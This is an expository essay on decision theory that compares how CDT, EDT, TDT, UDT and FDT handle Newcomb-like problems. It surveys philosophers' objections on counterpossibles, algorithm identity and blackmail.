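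A player who follows TDT refuses to pay, although the theory looks better suited to the problem because her answer and Omega's forecast come from the same computation. The forecast affects her winnings only if the coin lands heads. Once she has seen tails, she gives heads a probability of zero, so the $10,000 no longer counts in her calculation. She compares losing $100 with losing nothing.

Sources disagree about that verdict. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, TDT's answer "seems undefined". Yudkowsky wrote in 2009 that the player should pay, but that he had no general theory that gave this answer. He argued that an agent who expects many such offers would turn herself into one who pays. As the wiki points out, a CDT agent who expected repeated offers would apparently pay too, so his argument doesn't help with a single offer.

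A symmetrical version of the game makes it harder to argue that the payer has simply thrown away $100. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then gives the player $10,000 if she would also have paid on the other result. Someone who always pays ends up $9,900 ahead whichever side comes up, while someone who always refuses gets nothing. A CDT agent still refuses every time, because paying never causes the reward.

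### The ride and the full box

Parfit's hitchhiker, the stranded man whose face gives away his lies, presents a similar difficulty once he has reached the city. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), the rescue is worth $1,000,000 to him, he has promised to pay $1,000, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. The question is whether he should pay now that he is safe and only has to visit a cash machine.

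A CDT agent doesn't, since he has nothing more to gain from the driver. An EDT agent doesn't either, because he already knows he is safe and paying would only be news that he is $1,000 poorer. Both can foresee this, so the driver will probably leave them in the desert. If she is right 99% of the time about payers and refusers alike, the expected losses are

Payer: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

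Refuser: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Yudkowsky said in 2009 that TDT handles this case, meaning that a TDT agent pays. Whether the hitchhiker pays depends on how he treats the fact that he has reached the city. His arrival depends on the driver's forecast, which depends on the output of his computation. If he lets his arrival change when he imagines a different output, he concludes that he would have died in the desert if he refused, so he pays. If he holds his arrival fixed because he can see the city around him, refusing saves him $1,000, so he refuses. In the mugging, a TDT agent refuses on either approach because her computation has no influence on the coin.

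Yudkowsky and Soares pair the hitchhiker with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, taken from Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006). The predictor is again right 99% of the time. It puts $1,000,000 in box B only if it expects the player to leave the $1,000 in box A when she sees both boxes full. Suppose she does see both full. CDT and EDT agents take both, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. A TDT agent's choice depends on whether she holds the sight of the full box fixed, just as her choice in the hitchhiker problem depends on whether she holds her arrival fixed.

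Yudkowsky and Soares argue that leaving the $1,000 is "precisely equivalent" to paying the driver. In both cases, a predictor grants something worth a million dollars only to people who would then give up a thousand. Yet some philosophers would pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this is because of how the stories are told, since one draws attention to the money on the table and the other to a death in the desert. A hitchhiker who refused to pay would also be betraying somebody who saved his life. They conclude that intuitions this sensitive to presentation are poor evidence about which choice is rational.

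They also point out that CDT and EDT agents would bind themselves to leaving the $1,000 if they heard about the transparent boxes early enough, and that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing whether box B was full.

### Deciding as if before the evidence

Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, published a way around these problems in August 2009. His post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, appeared a few days before *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. He wrote it because he thought Yudkowsky was unlikely to publish TDT soon. Readers came to call his proposal updateless decision theory (UDT). A UDT agent responds to each observation in the way it would have judged best before observing anything.

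Dai describes the agent as a program, S. Its input, X, contains all its memories and sensory data, and it returns an output, Y. He also treats each possible world as a program, with S running somewhere inside it. The agent starts with a list of worlds it cares about and a weight for each. For each possible Y, it works out how those worlds would run if S returned Y on input X. It then returns the Y with the highest expected utility.

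Dai's agent doesn't change the weights it gives to possible worlds when it receives X. A TDT agent that sees tails stops counting the world where the coin landed heads. Dai's agent uses "tails" only to identify which of its outputs it is choosing, and still counts every world which that output affects. It can ignore the other worlds because they add the same amount to every option.

Dai writes the mugging as a short program in which the agent begins with $100. With a perfect predictor, the two options come to

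Pay: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050

Refuse: 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $100 = $100

so the agent pays, and the difference is Nesov's $4,950. The predictor can be much worse than perfect. Since the prize is a hundred times the payment, paying is worthwhile if it makes a forecast of "pay" more likely by anything over one percentage point. By the same method, a UDT agent pays the driver and leaves the $1,000 in the transparent box.

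Dai uses an example to show that an agent that never updates can still learn. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones, which are drawn without replacement. Before each draw, the agent states the probability that the next ball will be red, and it scores better the more accurate its probabilities are. The best plan is to say 1/2 at first, then 4/9 if the first ball was red or 5/9 if it was white. A UDT agent follows this plan because it is the best one available, so it gives the same answers as an agent that updates in the usual way.

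The 2009 version chooses a response only to the input the agent has received. A follow-up post in February 2010, presented as a bug fix, has the agent choose a policy, which specifies a response to each possible observation. Suppose two copies of an agent are in separate rooms, numbered 1 and 2, and win a prize only if one presses a red button and the other a blue one. A copy that considers only its own number has no reason to prefer either colour. If each copy instead works out the best policy for both numbers, and they break ties in the same way, they can both settle on "red in room 1, blue in room 2". Soares and Fallenstein call this policy selection. They note that an agent who selects policies can always choose to respond to evidence in the ordinary way, but an agent who updates first can't always act as though she had selected a policy.

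This flexibility makes the starting probabilities much more important. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined No-mega, a being that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Let *p* be the probability, judged in advance, that a player will meet No-mega and not Omega. Payers can expect (1 − p) × $4,950 and refusers p × $10,000, so paying is the better policy only if *p* is below about 33%. An updateless agent still uses this early estimate after meeting Omega, even though she then knows which being she faces. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a later LessWrong essay, treats this as a general trade-off between letting future acts depend on new information and not doing so. An agent that starts with a bad estimate can therefore commit itself to a bad policy that ordinary updating would have corrected.

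### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares presented functional decision theory (FDT) as a rival to CDT and EDT, in a single paper that philosophers could examine. An FDT agent treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?"

Functional decision theory relies on a relation called subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of each depends subjunctively on that function. A calculator in Mongolia and one on Neptune are related in this way when they perform the same calculation, even if they have no common history. Causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever her calculator shows, her note depends on the display both causally and subjunctively. Coincidence doesn't create subjunctive dependence. If the Paris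 calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the Tokyo calculator would still be pink if the scribe had bought a green one.

FDT agents follow subjunctive dependence where CDT agents follow only causal dependence. With F(x) as shorthand for the output of the agent's decision function when she observes *x*, the formulas are

CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(F(x) = a))

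P is the agent's set of probabilities, and G is her diagram of what depends on what. For CDT, G contains only causal links, while for FDT it also contains logical ones. V is the utility of the outcome, and E is the expected value of that utility. "Argmaxₐ" means "the available act *a* that makes the following quantity highest", and "do" means the same as before.

The CDT and FDT formulas differ in two places. Like a TDT agent, an FDT agent sets an output instead of a physical act. A CDT agent also conditions on her observation, through the term Obs = x, which removes every world where she would have seen something else, while an FDT agent uses her observation only to determine which output she is setting.

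In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, an FDT agent who sees box B full therefore sets F(full). Let *q* be the probability that she would take both boxes if she saw box B empty. Then

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q

Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q

Someone who sees an empty box B does best to take both boxes, so *q* should be 1. Her expected total is then $990,010 if her policy is to leave the $1,000 behind when box B is full, and $11,000 if her policy is to take both boxes, so she leaves the $1,000 behind.

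She does this sum while looking at a million dollars, and she assumes that a different answer would probably have left the box empty. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this is odd but reply, much as Yudkowsky did about Bob, that CDT agents imagine impossible things too. But the one two-boxer in a hundred whom the predictor misjudges leaves with $1,001,000, and nobody who sees a full box gains money by taking only that box. The argument for FDT depends on how often each kind of agent sees a full box, and critics dispute whether that is the right thing to count.

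The 2017 paper doesn't discuss the counterfactual mugging, but under its formula the agent pays. She sets F(tails), keeps the coin at even odds, and compares an expected $4,950 for paying with nothing for refusing. The table compares the theories, using EDT without the metatickle defence.

| Problem | CDT | EDT | TDT | UDT and FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Takes both boxes | Takes one box | Takes one box | Takes one box |
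| Parfit's hitchhiker, once in the city | Refuses | Refuses | Pays, according to Yudkowsky; refuses if he holds his arrival fixed | Pays |
| Transparent boxes, both full | Takes both boxes | Takes both boxes | Takes one box, unless she holds what she sees fixed | Takes one box |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses if she updates on the coin; "undefined" in the LessWrong Wiki | Pays |

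FDT keeps TDT's central rule and its use of diagrams. It takes from UDT the idea that the agent should not discard worlds that conflict with what it has seen. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy, as in the later form of UDT. In their paper the agent chooses single acts because these are easier to explain, and they think the difference matters only in some problems with several agents.

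FDT needs both ideas. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a CDT agent who selected policies but considered only causal links would still do badly against someone who predicted her from an old copy of her program.

Neither successor solves TDT's problem of drawing the right diagram. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the diagram, G, is given, and they call working it out from observation perhaps the largest open problem in their theory. Soares and Fallenstein explain that an agent would have to recognise her own algorithm in a world made of molecules, even if another machine ran it in an unfamiliar programming language. She would also need to know how her output relates to that of an opponent who copies her only 80% of the time.

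They also describe a form of UDT that needs no diagram. For each possible outcome, from best to worst, the agent looks for a mathematical proof that one of her policies would lead to it. This can work in simple worlds without chance, but it has a strange weakness. Suppose that she and a human each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The human reasons that she will predict his number and adjust to it, so he writes 9. Because she predicts this, she writes 1 and gets the smaller share.

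Researchers are still working on these theories. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study several versions of UDT and sketch conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility would keep its way of deciding over time.

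## What do philosophers object to, and what are the replies?

Philosophers have directed most of their criticism at FDT, because Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their paper on it for philosophers, but much of the criticism applies to TDT too. TDT and FDT agents both choose by supposing that a fixed computation gives some output, whether or not it does, so an objection to that step counts against both theories. The theories can recommend different choices once an agent has seen something relevant, such as what is in a box, so objections based on such cases may apply only to FDT.

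### A referee's report

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. He advised the editors to accept a resubmission with major revisions. They rejected it because it had already gone through one round of revision and still had serious problems. Schwarz published an edited version of his report on his blog, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz 2018).

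He separates his reasons for thinking the theory wrong from his explanation of why it has had so little success in academic philosophy. He says that disagreeing with a paper is no reason to reject it, since "I'm rarely convinced by arguments I read in published papers". He expects a paper to make a significant point, write it up clearly, place it correctly in the existing literature and support it with coherent arguments. He thought this paper made a significant point but fell short on the other three.

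Yudkowsky and Soares did not mention David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* or Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory, although both closely resemble FDT and start from similar cases. They discussed Pearl's version of CDT and ignored almost all the more detailed versions. They also wrote as if everyone agreed that CDT and EDT give wrong answers in certain well-known cases, but defenders of those theories dispute this.

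Another complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares seemed to describe FDT in two different ways. Suppose that a player can see that box B is empty. In ordinary English, if she took only that box, she would get an empty box. Schwarz found passages where Yudkowsky and Soares seemed to say she would get a million dollars, which would make FDT a version of CDT with strange views about what would happen. In other passages they asked what would happen if FDT's output were "one box". A million is a sensible answer to that question, because the predictor would probably have foreseen the output. Schwarz advised them to ask only about the output. The formula in their paper is already based on the output, so the fault is more in the presentation than in the theory.

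Schwarz denies that the editors rejected the paper because its authors were outsiders. Highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions, and he thought this paper could probably have been published after a few more rounds of major revision. Its rejection is therefore weak evidence about whether FDT is true.

### The bomb in the left box

Schwarz objects to what the theory recommends when an agent can see a million dollars in one box and a thousand in another, and can take both. He thinks it insane to leave the thousand on the grounds that people who would leave it are more likely to find the million. He also thinks it insane to refuse to pay a blackmailer a dollar when paying would end the demands. But he concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

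In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a case in which FDT's answer does the agent much more harm. The agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if it is taken. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in Left if she expected the agent to take Right, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take Left. The predictor's failure rate was one in a trillion trillion. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and will never again face a choice that anyone has predicted.

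The post *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* specifies that the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left. Without this detail, an agent who always did the opposite of what the boxes implied would make such an accurate predictor impossible.

Let ε be the failure rate, 10⁻²⁴, and let D be the sum of money whose loss would be as bad for the agent as death. Judged before she sees the boxes, the expected losses are

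Take Left: ε × D

Take Right: (1 − ε) × $100, or almost exactly $100

Taking Left is the better policy unless the agent values her life at more than $10²⁶. At $10 million, the risk has an expected cost of $10⁻¹⁷. An FDT agent therefore takes Left, even though she can see the bomb.

MacAskill says this violates a principle he calls guaranteed payoffs, under which an agent who knows exactly what each option will bring her should take the best one. Here she knows that Left means death and Right means losing $100.

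Defenders reply that he is judging a policy by the one case where it fails. Out of a trillion trillion agents who would take Left, about one burns to death and the others pay nothing, while nearly all the agents who would take Right lose $100. People who drive across town to save $100 run a far greater risk, and nobody calls them irrational because one of them dies in a crash. In *Anyone want to debate publicly about FDT?*, a defender rejects the principle of guaranteed payoffs because it rules out a wide class of desirable behaviour, such as the hitchhiker paying the driver. Once the hitchhiker is in the city, he knows that paying will cost him $1,000 and refusing will cost him nothing, so the principle requires him to refuse.

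The comparison with driving is incomplete, though, because the agent looking at the bomb can still take Right, whereas a driver who has crashed can't go back and stay at home. Defenders answer that the predictor sets the bomb for agents who would take Right. Both statements are true, and the dispute is over which should guide the agent's choice now.

Some defenders try to avoid the dispute by saying that the agent can't tell whether she is real or the predictor's simulation. The blog post *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* reports this as a common answer in Newcomb's problem. The answer gives little support to FDT, because a CDT agent who thought she might be the simulation, and cared about the real agent's winnings, could also take one box. If she were the simulation, her choice would cause the predictor to fill the real box. The answer also fails if the predictor doesn't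 run simulations.

A LessWrong member called dxu made a related argument against Schwarz that doesn't rely on simulations. The person in the story may be only a hypothetical version of the agent, whose response the predictor considered, and her decision determines whether anyone real ever ends up in that situation. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical.

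MacAskill's bomb case is a problem for FDT and UDT. Whether it is also a problem for TDT depends on whether a TDT agent holds her observations fixed when she decides. If she does, she pays $100 to avoid the bomb and lives. But she should then also hold her observations fixed in the hitchhiker case, where she would refuse to pay the driver once she reached the city, contrary to Yudkowsky's answer.

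### A father who used the same theory

Schwarz also invented a case in which FDT agents seem to do worse. Someone is deciding whether to have children. She knows that having them would make her miserable, though she would much rather live miserably than never have existed. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT.

Suppose a woman will be miserable if she has children and happy if she doesn't. A happy life is worth 100 to her, a miserable one 40 and never existing 0. There is a 90% chance that her father chose whatever FDT outputs for this problem, and a 10% chance that he did the opposite. Under FDT, having children is worth 0.9 × 40 = 36 and not having them is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, so an FDT agent has children and is miserable. A CDT agent reasons that she already exists, so she doesn't have children and is happy.

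Heighn, a LessWrong contributor, replied that the story doesn't compare the theories fairly, because making the father an FDT agent penalizes FDT agents (quoted in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*). The CDT agent is happy only because her father followed a theory that she rejects. If each father had used the same theory as his child, most CDT agents would never have been born.

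Heighn's complaint is consistent with Yudkowsky's test for a fair problem. In Schwarz's story, two people who both decide against children can have different prospects because only one of them runs the same computation as her father, so the payoffs depend on more than the choice. This defends the claim that FDT agents do best on fair problems, but in this family the CDT agent is still better off. A TDT agent who holds her own existence fixed would make the same choice as the CDT agent.

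### Is success the measure?

Defenders of TDT and FDT often point out that agents who follow these theories end up richer in Newcomb's problem. Greene (2018) defends judging theories by such results in *Success-First Decision Theories*. He calls a theory "success-first" if it makes its followers rich where there are Newcomb problems and also outperforms its rivals in other cases. EDT doesn't qualify, because EDT agents take both boxes when they can see inside them and so tend to end up poor.

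Greene compares a decision theorist to a researcher testing a drug, who varies the treatment and controls for everything the treatment doesn't affect. An experimenter studying Newcomb's problem could vary the act while holding the prediction fixed, and would find that people get $1,000 more by taking both boxes than by taking one. Or he could vary the theory people use to decide, and let the predictor examine each person. He would then find that people whose theory favours one box tend to get $1 million, while the others tend to get $1,000. Both experiments measure causal effects. Greene concludes that a one-boxer can accept everything a two-boxer believes about causes, and that they really disagree about what to test.

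His precedent comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. Two people in separate rooms each say "heads" or "tails", and they win a prize if they match. Standard game theory gives them no reason to prefer either word, so players who rely on it pick at random and win half the time. Most people say "heads" and do better. Schelling thought the best rule anyone could find for such a game was therefore rational, even if nobody could derive it from axioms.

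Greene thinks the largest obstacle is that a rational choice depends on what the agent believes, and nobody can run an experiment on a set of beliefs. He proposes describing the agent's beliefs in full, imagining a situation in which they are accurate, and working out which acts or theories do best there on average.

A causal decision theorist can accept all these results and still take both boxes, saying, as Lewis did, that the predictor has decided to reward irrationality. Greene quotes a version by Joyce in which this answer seems natural. On Monday a psychologist offers a man a thousand-dollar bill. The previous Friday, the psychologist put a million dollars in the man's bank account if he expected the man to refuse, and nothing if he expected him to accept. The man can't change his balance by refusing the bill. On this view, Greene's second experiment shows which theory it would pay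 to have, not what the man should do on Monday. This objection applies to TDT as much as to FDT.

*Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* defines decision theories as theories about which choices are rational, not about which dispositions are useful or how to program an AI. One reader replied that anyone can win an argument by choosing the definitions. The reply is fair, because the dispute is about whether a theory of choice should also be a good one to have.

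Schwarz also argues about design. He grants that, over a lifetime, purely selfish agents might do better with FDT in a world like ours, but replies that an engineer could build a CDT agent that cares about other people. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, two clones get five years each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A CDT agent who minds her clone's sentence as much as her own tries to minimize their total sentence. If the clone confesses, the total is ten years whatever she does. If the clone stays silent, the total is two years if she also stays silent and ten if she confesses. Her silence therefore can't increase the total and may reduce it. She would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that such problems practically never come up.

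He also doubts that anyone can define a "fair" problem without favoring one decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT agents do at least as well as others whenever the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves, or would behave, in the problem at hand. A causal theorist can say that Newcomb's problem fails this test, because the outcome also depends on the contents of a box, which the agent can't affect. An evidential theorist can read "depends" in terms of evidence, and then EDT agents often do best. FDT agents do best only if "depends" is read in a way that favors FDT. Yudkowsky's test for TDT has the same weakness, because it too counts a forecast of the choice as part of the choice.

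### Death in Damascus

A defense of FDT eventually passed peer review. The *Journal of Philosophy* published *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares, in 2020. The title comes from an old story Gibbard and Harper brought into decision theory. Death tells a woman in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo. He has already predicted which city she will be in and chosen to wait there, and his predictions are almost never wrong.

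Suppose the journey costs $1,000 and survival is worth $1,000,000 to her. If she follows CDT and expects to stay, she infers that Death will be in Damascus and wants to leave. Once she expects to leave, she infers that he will be in Aleppo and wants to stay. She is indifferent between them only when she thinks there is a 50.05% chance that he is in Damascus. An FDT or TDT agent reasons that Death will almost certainly be wherever her decision procedure sends her. She expects to die in either city, so she stays and saves the $1,000.

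Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, devised a related case in which the agent can pay to use a coin whose fall Death can't predict. An FDT agent would pay nearly half a million dollars for it, because it raises her chance of survival from almost nothing to one half. A CDT agent who thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city believes she already has even odds of surviving, so she won't pay. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against CDT. Schwarz says most causal decision theorists don't agree that their theory gets the case wrong.

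More philosophers still favour taking both boxes than taking one. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's latest PhilPapers Survey, from 2020, about 39% of respondents accepted or leaned towards two boxes and about 31% towards one. In their 2009 survey, the figures were about 31% and 21%. Neither survey measures support for FDT, since a philosopher may take one box because she accepts EDT.

### When do two machines run the same algorithm?

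TDT and FDT agents take one box only if the predictor's forecast depends on the computation they are running. MacAskill points out that a predictor may use a simpler method. Perhaps Scots tend to take one box and English people two, and the predictor finds out where each player comes from. Because this method involves nothing like the player's reasoning, an FDT agent would treat the forecast like the gene in the gum problem, as merely correlated with her choice, and would take both boxes. So FDT agents two-box in many versions of the problem that was supposed to show their advantage.

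MacAskill then considers the cases between the two extremes. The predictor could replace its rule about Scots with a slightly more detailed one about personality, then with a rough model of how the player thinks, and so on up to a full simulation. At some step the method starts to count as the player's own algorithm, and the recommended choice changes from taking two boxes to taking one. MacAskill finds this jump arbitrary, because the methods just before and after it might be almost identical and the predictor might be equally accurate throughout.

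An agent can smooth out the jump by assigning a probability to the claim that the predictor's method matches hers. The value she expects from one-boxing then rises gradually with that probability, and she switches to one-boxing when the probability passes one in a thousand. Any agent who compares expected values must switch at some threshold. This reply assumes that there is a fact about whether the two methods match.

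MacAskill argues that there may be no fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. He describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever an ordinary one would show none, and no sign whenever an ordinary one would show a minus. If the sign means "negative" in that country, the machine works out the answer and then reverses its sign. If it means "positive", the machine does the same calculation as an ordinary one and writes the result differently. The physical process is the same either way, and MacAskill thinks nothing else settles which algorithm the machine runs.

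*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* replies to critics like MacAskill by appealing to the definition of subjunctive dependence. If a player and her predictor both depend on her decision procedure, one-boxing follows. But MacAskill questions whether they both depend on it. A better reply is that people who use the foreign calculator settle what its sign means by how they use it, and the predictor likewise uses a forecast to decide whether to fill the box. This helps with notation but leaves open how closely a rough model must resemble a mind before the two count as running the same function.

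FDT agents who deal with one another face the same difficulty. In *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma*, loops (2026) imagines 1,000 agents who are numbered 1 to 1,000 and can't communicate. Each may pay $1 to volunteer. If anyone does, everyone who didn't gets $1 million. CDT and EDT agents never volunteer, so they get nothing. Agents who choose whole policies by FDT can settle on "only number 1 volunteers", which is worth about $999,000 to each of them before they learn their numbers. But 999 other policies, such as "only number 2 volunteers", are just as good, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't specify how to break ties. Agents who all accept FDT can therefore still run different algorithms, and if they break ties differently, several may volunteer, or none.

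These objections apply fully to TDT, because Yudkowsky's 2010 diagrams also need a node for "the agent's computation", with arrows to everything that runs it, and someone has to decide where the arrows go.

### Supposing what is mathematically false

The deepest difficulty is working out what else would be true, including how much money would be in box B, if an agent's computation gave an output that it doesn't give. Such an output is mathematically impossible, and philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a counterpossible. The difficulty remains even when everyone agrees about which machines run the algorithm.

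CDT agents have an easier task. Kocurek explains in *Counterpossibles, FDT, and Artificial Agents* that they use imaging to work out an act's expected utility. Roughly, the agent takes each world that she might be in and moves its probability to the most similar world in which she performs the act. She can do this for taking both boxes, because there are possible worlds in which she takes them. But a TDT or FDT agent has nowhere to move the probability, because there is no possible world in which a fixed computation has a different result, or in which 678 × 987 is 669,168.

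A reasoner can't simply add a mathematical falsehood to her beliefs and see what follows, because everything follows. If 678 × 987, which is 669,186, were 669,168, then 669,186 would equal 669,168. Subtracting 669,168 from both sides gives 18 = 0, and dividing by 18 gives 1 = 0. Multiplying both sides by a million dollars then gives $1,000,000 = $0, so an empty box and a box with a million dollars in it would hold the same amount. Schwarz applies this point to FDT. If supposing works as it does in a proof by contradiction, then had FDT's output been "two boxes", box B would have been empty, would have held a million dollars, and would have held a round square.

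The agent therefore has to keep some mathematical truths and give up others. Schwarz doubts that her resulting degrees of belief can still be probabilities. She presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, which entail that her supposition is false. Standard probability theory then requires her to be certain that it is false, yet she treats it as true. Yudkowsky and Soares had claimed that they could adapt a theorem by Joyce that derives CDT's formula from conditions on rational preference. Schwarz points out that the theorem assumes coherent probabilities.

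He also asks whether an agent who imagines FDT giving a different output in one problem must also imagine its outputs in other problems changing. Suppose FDT actually outputs B in one problem and B′ in another, and an agent in the first problem considers what would happen if FDT output A there. If she can't hold B′ fixed, she might choose an act in the first problem because of the benefits of a different act in the second.

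Yudkowsky and Soares reply that causal decision theorists imagine impossible things too, but Schwarz rejects this. He argues that when such theorists ask what would happen if an agent took one box, they imagine her deciding to take it, and an agent who decides that way is possible. He seems right, at least for theories like Lewis's. He wonders why an FDT agent can't similarly suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes one box". That supposition would remove the contradiction, but by itself it implies nothing about what her copy or her predictor would do, so she would need another way to connect them with her choice.

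Soares's defence is more ambitious. He argues that "all decision-making power comes from the ability to induce contradictions", a line that a reader quotes under Schwarz's post. Programmers write a program to compare options and output the best one so that outputting a worse one would be a contradiction. Any deterministic agent who considers an option she will reject is therefore considering something impossible. This shows that the problem is common, but not how she should reason about the option.

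Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that nobody will ever find out how to work out what would have happened if an algorithm had given a different output. In her 2020 critique, *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, a robot learns that its source code is "A" and believes that it is free to do X or Y. It does X. Later it runs A on what it had observed and finds that the output is X. If it then asks what would have happened had it done Y, it seems to be asking about a world in which A gives an output that A doesn't give.

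She made the argument more exact in October 2026, in *A cat-belling problem for FDT* (jessicata 2026). The title refers to the fable of the mice who agree to hang a bell on the cat but can't say who will do it. She starts with a consistent system of axioms, such as the standard axioms for whole numbers, that can prove what a program returns whenever the program stops. She defines a computational logical counterfactual as a false supposition about whether some program stops on a given input or what it returns, or any supposition that provably implies one. Since the system already proves the true output, adding a different one makes it inconsistent, and any statement can then be proved, as happened with the product.

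Taylor first argues for the weaker conclusion that finding an account of computational logical counterfactuals is difficult, impossible or not a well-posed problem. She herself thinks the problem is not well posed. In her view, these counterfactuals do not exist, and since FDT needs them, nobody can formalise it adequately. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that their formula rests on "shakier philosophical foundations" than one built on causes alone, but elsewhere they call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". Taylor argues that it is philosophical as well as difficult.

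Taylor limits her argument to the formula in the 2017 paper and explicitly excludes TDT and UDT. This does little to protect TDT, because a TDT agent also supposes that a fixed computation has outputs it may not actually have. If Taylor is right that no such suppositions make sense, TDT's rule for choosing needs to be replaced too.

One response is that a different logic could stop everything from following from an impossible premise. *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, an essay that quotes the FDT paper on counterpossibles, says that modelling them isn't that hard and mentions a framework called hyperlogic. It objects instead that FDT doesn't specify what depends on what when something changes. A third calculator might find 678 × 987 by subtracting 678 × 13 from 678 × 1,000. If the product were 669,168, would this calculator show 669,168 too? If so, one of the two easier products or the subtraction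 must also be wrong. If not, two correct methods for the same calculation give different answers. Yudkowsky needs the third calculator to agree, because he wants a predictor who reaches Andy's decision by a shortcut to count as predicting the same computation. But neither TDT nor FDT has a rule that determines which other truths would then have to be false.

Others have tried to defend counterfactuals by requiring less of them. Chris_Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, offered a philosophical foundation and an informal scheme, and left the formal version for later. A month after Taylor's post, transhumanist_atom_understander (2026) addressed the same problem, without mentioning her, in a parable called *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court*. A robot guarantees to deliver pizza by the shortest route and takes an hour. The customer sues, and uses a standard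 simulation of the launch to show that another route would have taken 15 minutes. The robot objects that a complete simulation of its station, including the robot's own program, could never contain a launch on that route. The judge accepts the customer's simulation. Another robot later explains that every delivery robot tries the complete simulation once and runs out of memory, because the simulated robot starts a simulation of itself, and so on.

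The customer has the better argument. A model that leaves out the robot's program and treats the launch speed as a choice gives a definite answer, which is all ordinary planning needs. But a CDT agent could use the same model. TDT and FDT agents differ from a CDT agent only when somebody has predicted or copied their program, and then the forecast depends on the program, which the model leaves out. The narrator ends by wondering whether one could simulate the whole station and still use the result to plan.

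A correspondent in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) suggests a more modest role for the theory. He thinks decision theorists have always had the right rules but have misdescribed problems with very good predictors. In his view, FDT describes these problems correctly by treating an algorithm's possible outputs, rather than physical acts, as the options, and standard methods can then solve them. This is enough for puzzles like Andy's, which specify who has copied whom and so don't require a general theory of impossible worlds. It doesn't help an agent who has to discover for herself what depends on her algorithm.

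One form of UDT chooses actions by searching for proofs, which creates another problem. Logicians count "if P, then Q" as true whenever P is false. An agent that can take either $5 or $10 might prove "if I take the $10, I get nothing" and therefore take the $5. Because it never takes the $10, the statement it proved is true, and it has made no error in logic. Researchers call this the five-and-ten problem, and in some simple designs the agent can find such a proof.

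An agent could instead treat her computation's output as a fact she hasn't yet learned, and ask how likely each outcome is given that the output is "one box", rather than what would be true if the output were different. Taylor calls this approach logical EDT and leaves it out of her criticism. It needs no impossible worlds, since the agent doesn't yet know which answer is false, and it still leads her to cooperate with an exact copy. But the agent is again treating her decision as evidence. If people with the abscess gene reason differently from people without it, learning that her reasoning ends in "chew" is evidence that she has the gene, and she needs something like the tickle defence to justify chewing the gum.

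## Do these theories say that one should give in to threats?

A CDT agent gives in to a threat if she believes it and would lose less by paying. An FDT agent refuses if the blackmailer predicts responses well enough that he usually leaves people who refuse alone. The two theories disagree here for the same reason as in Newcomb's problem. A careful blackmailer considers whether his victim will pay before he threatens her, so a disposition to refuse can deter him. It is harder to say what she should do if he threatens her anyway.

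### A threat that carries itself out

Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, reduced blackmail to a game in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener then either accepts her choice or punishes her. He pointed out that threats are hard to believe because carrying one out usually harms the threatener or is even irrational. A CDT agent therefore first estimates how likely the punishment is. If paying costs $1,000 and the punishment would cost $10,000, she pays when she thinks the chance of punishment is above 10%.

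A CDT agent also counts later effects. *Factors of extortion scenarios* explains that meeting a demand for $10,000 may cost far more than $10,000 if it encourages other people to make threats. The agent may well refuse a bully who would return next week. She pays when she believes the threat and doesn't expect paying to lead to further threats.

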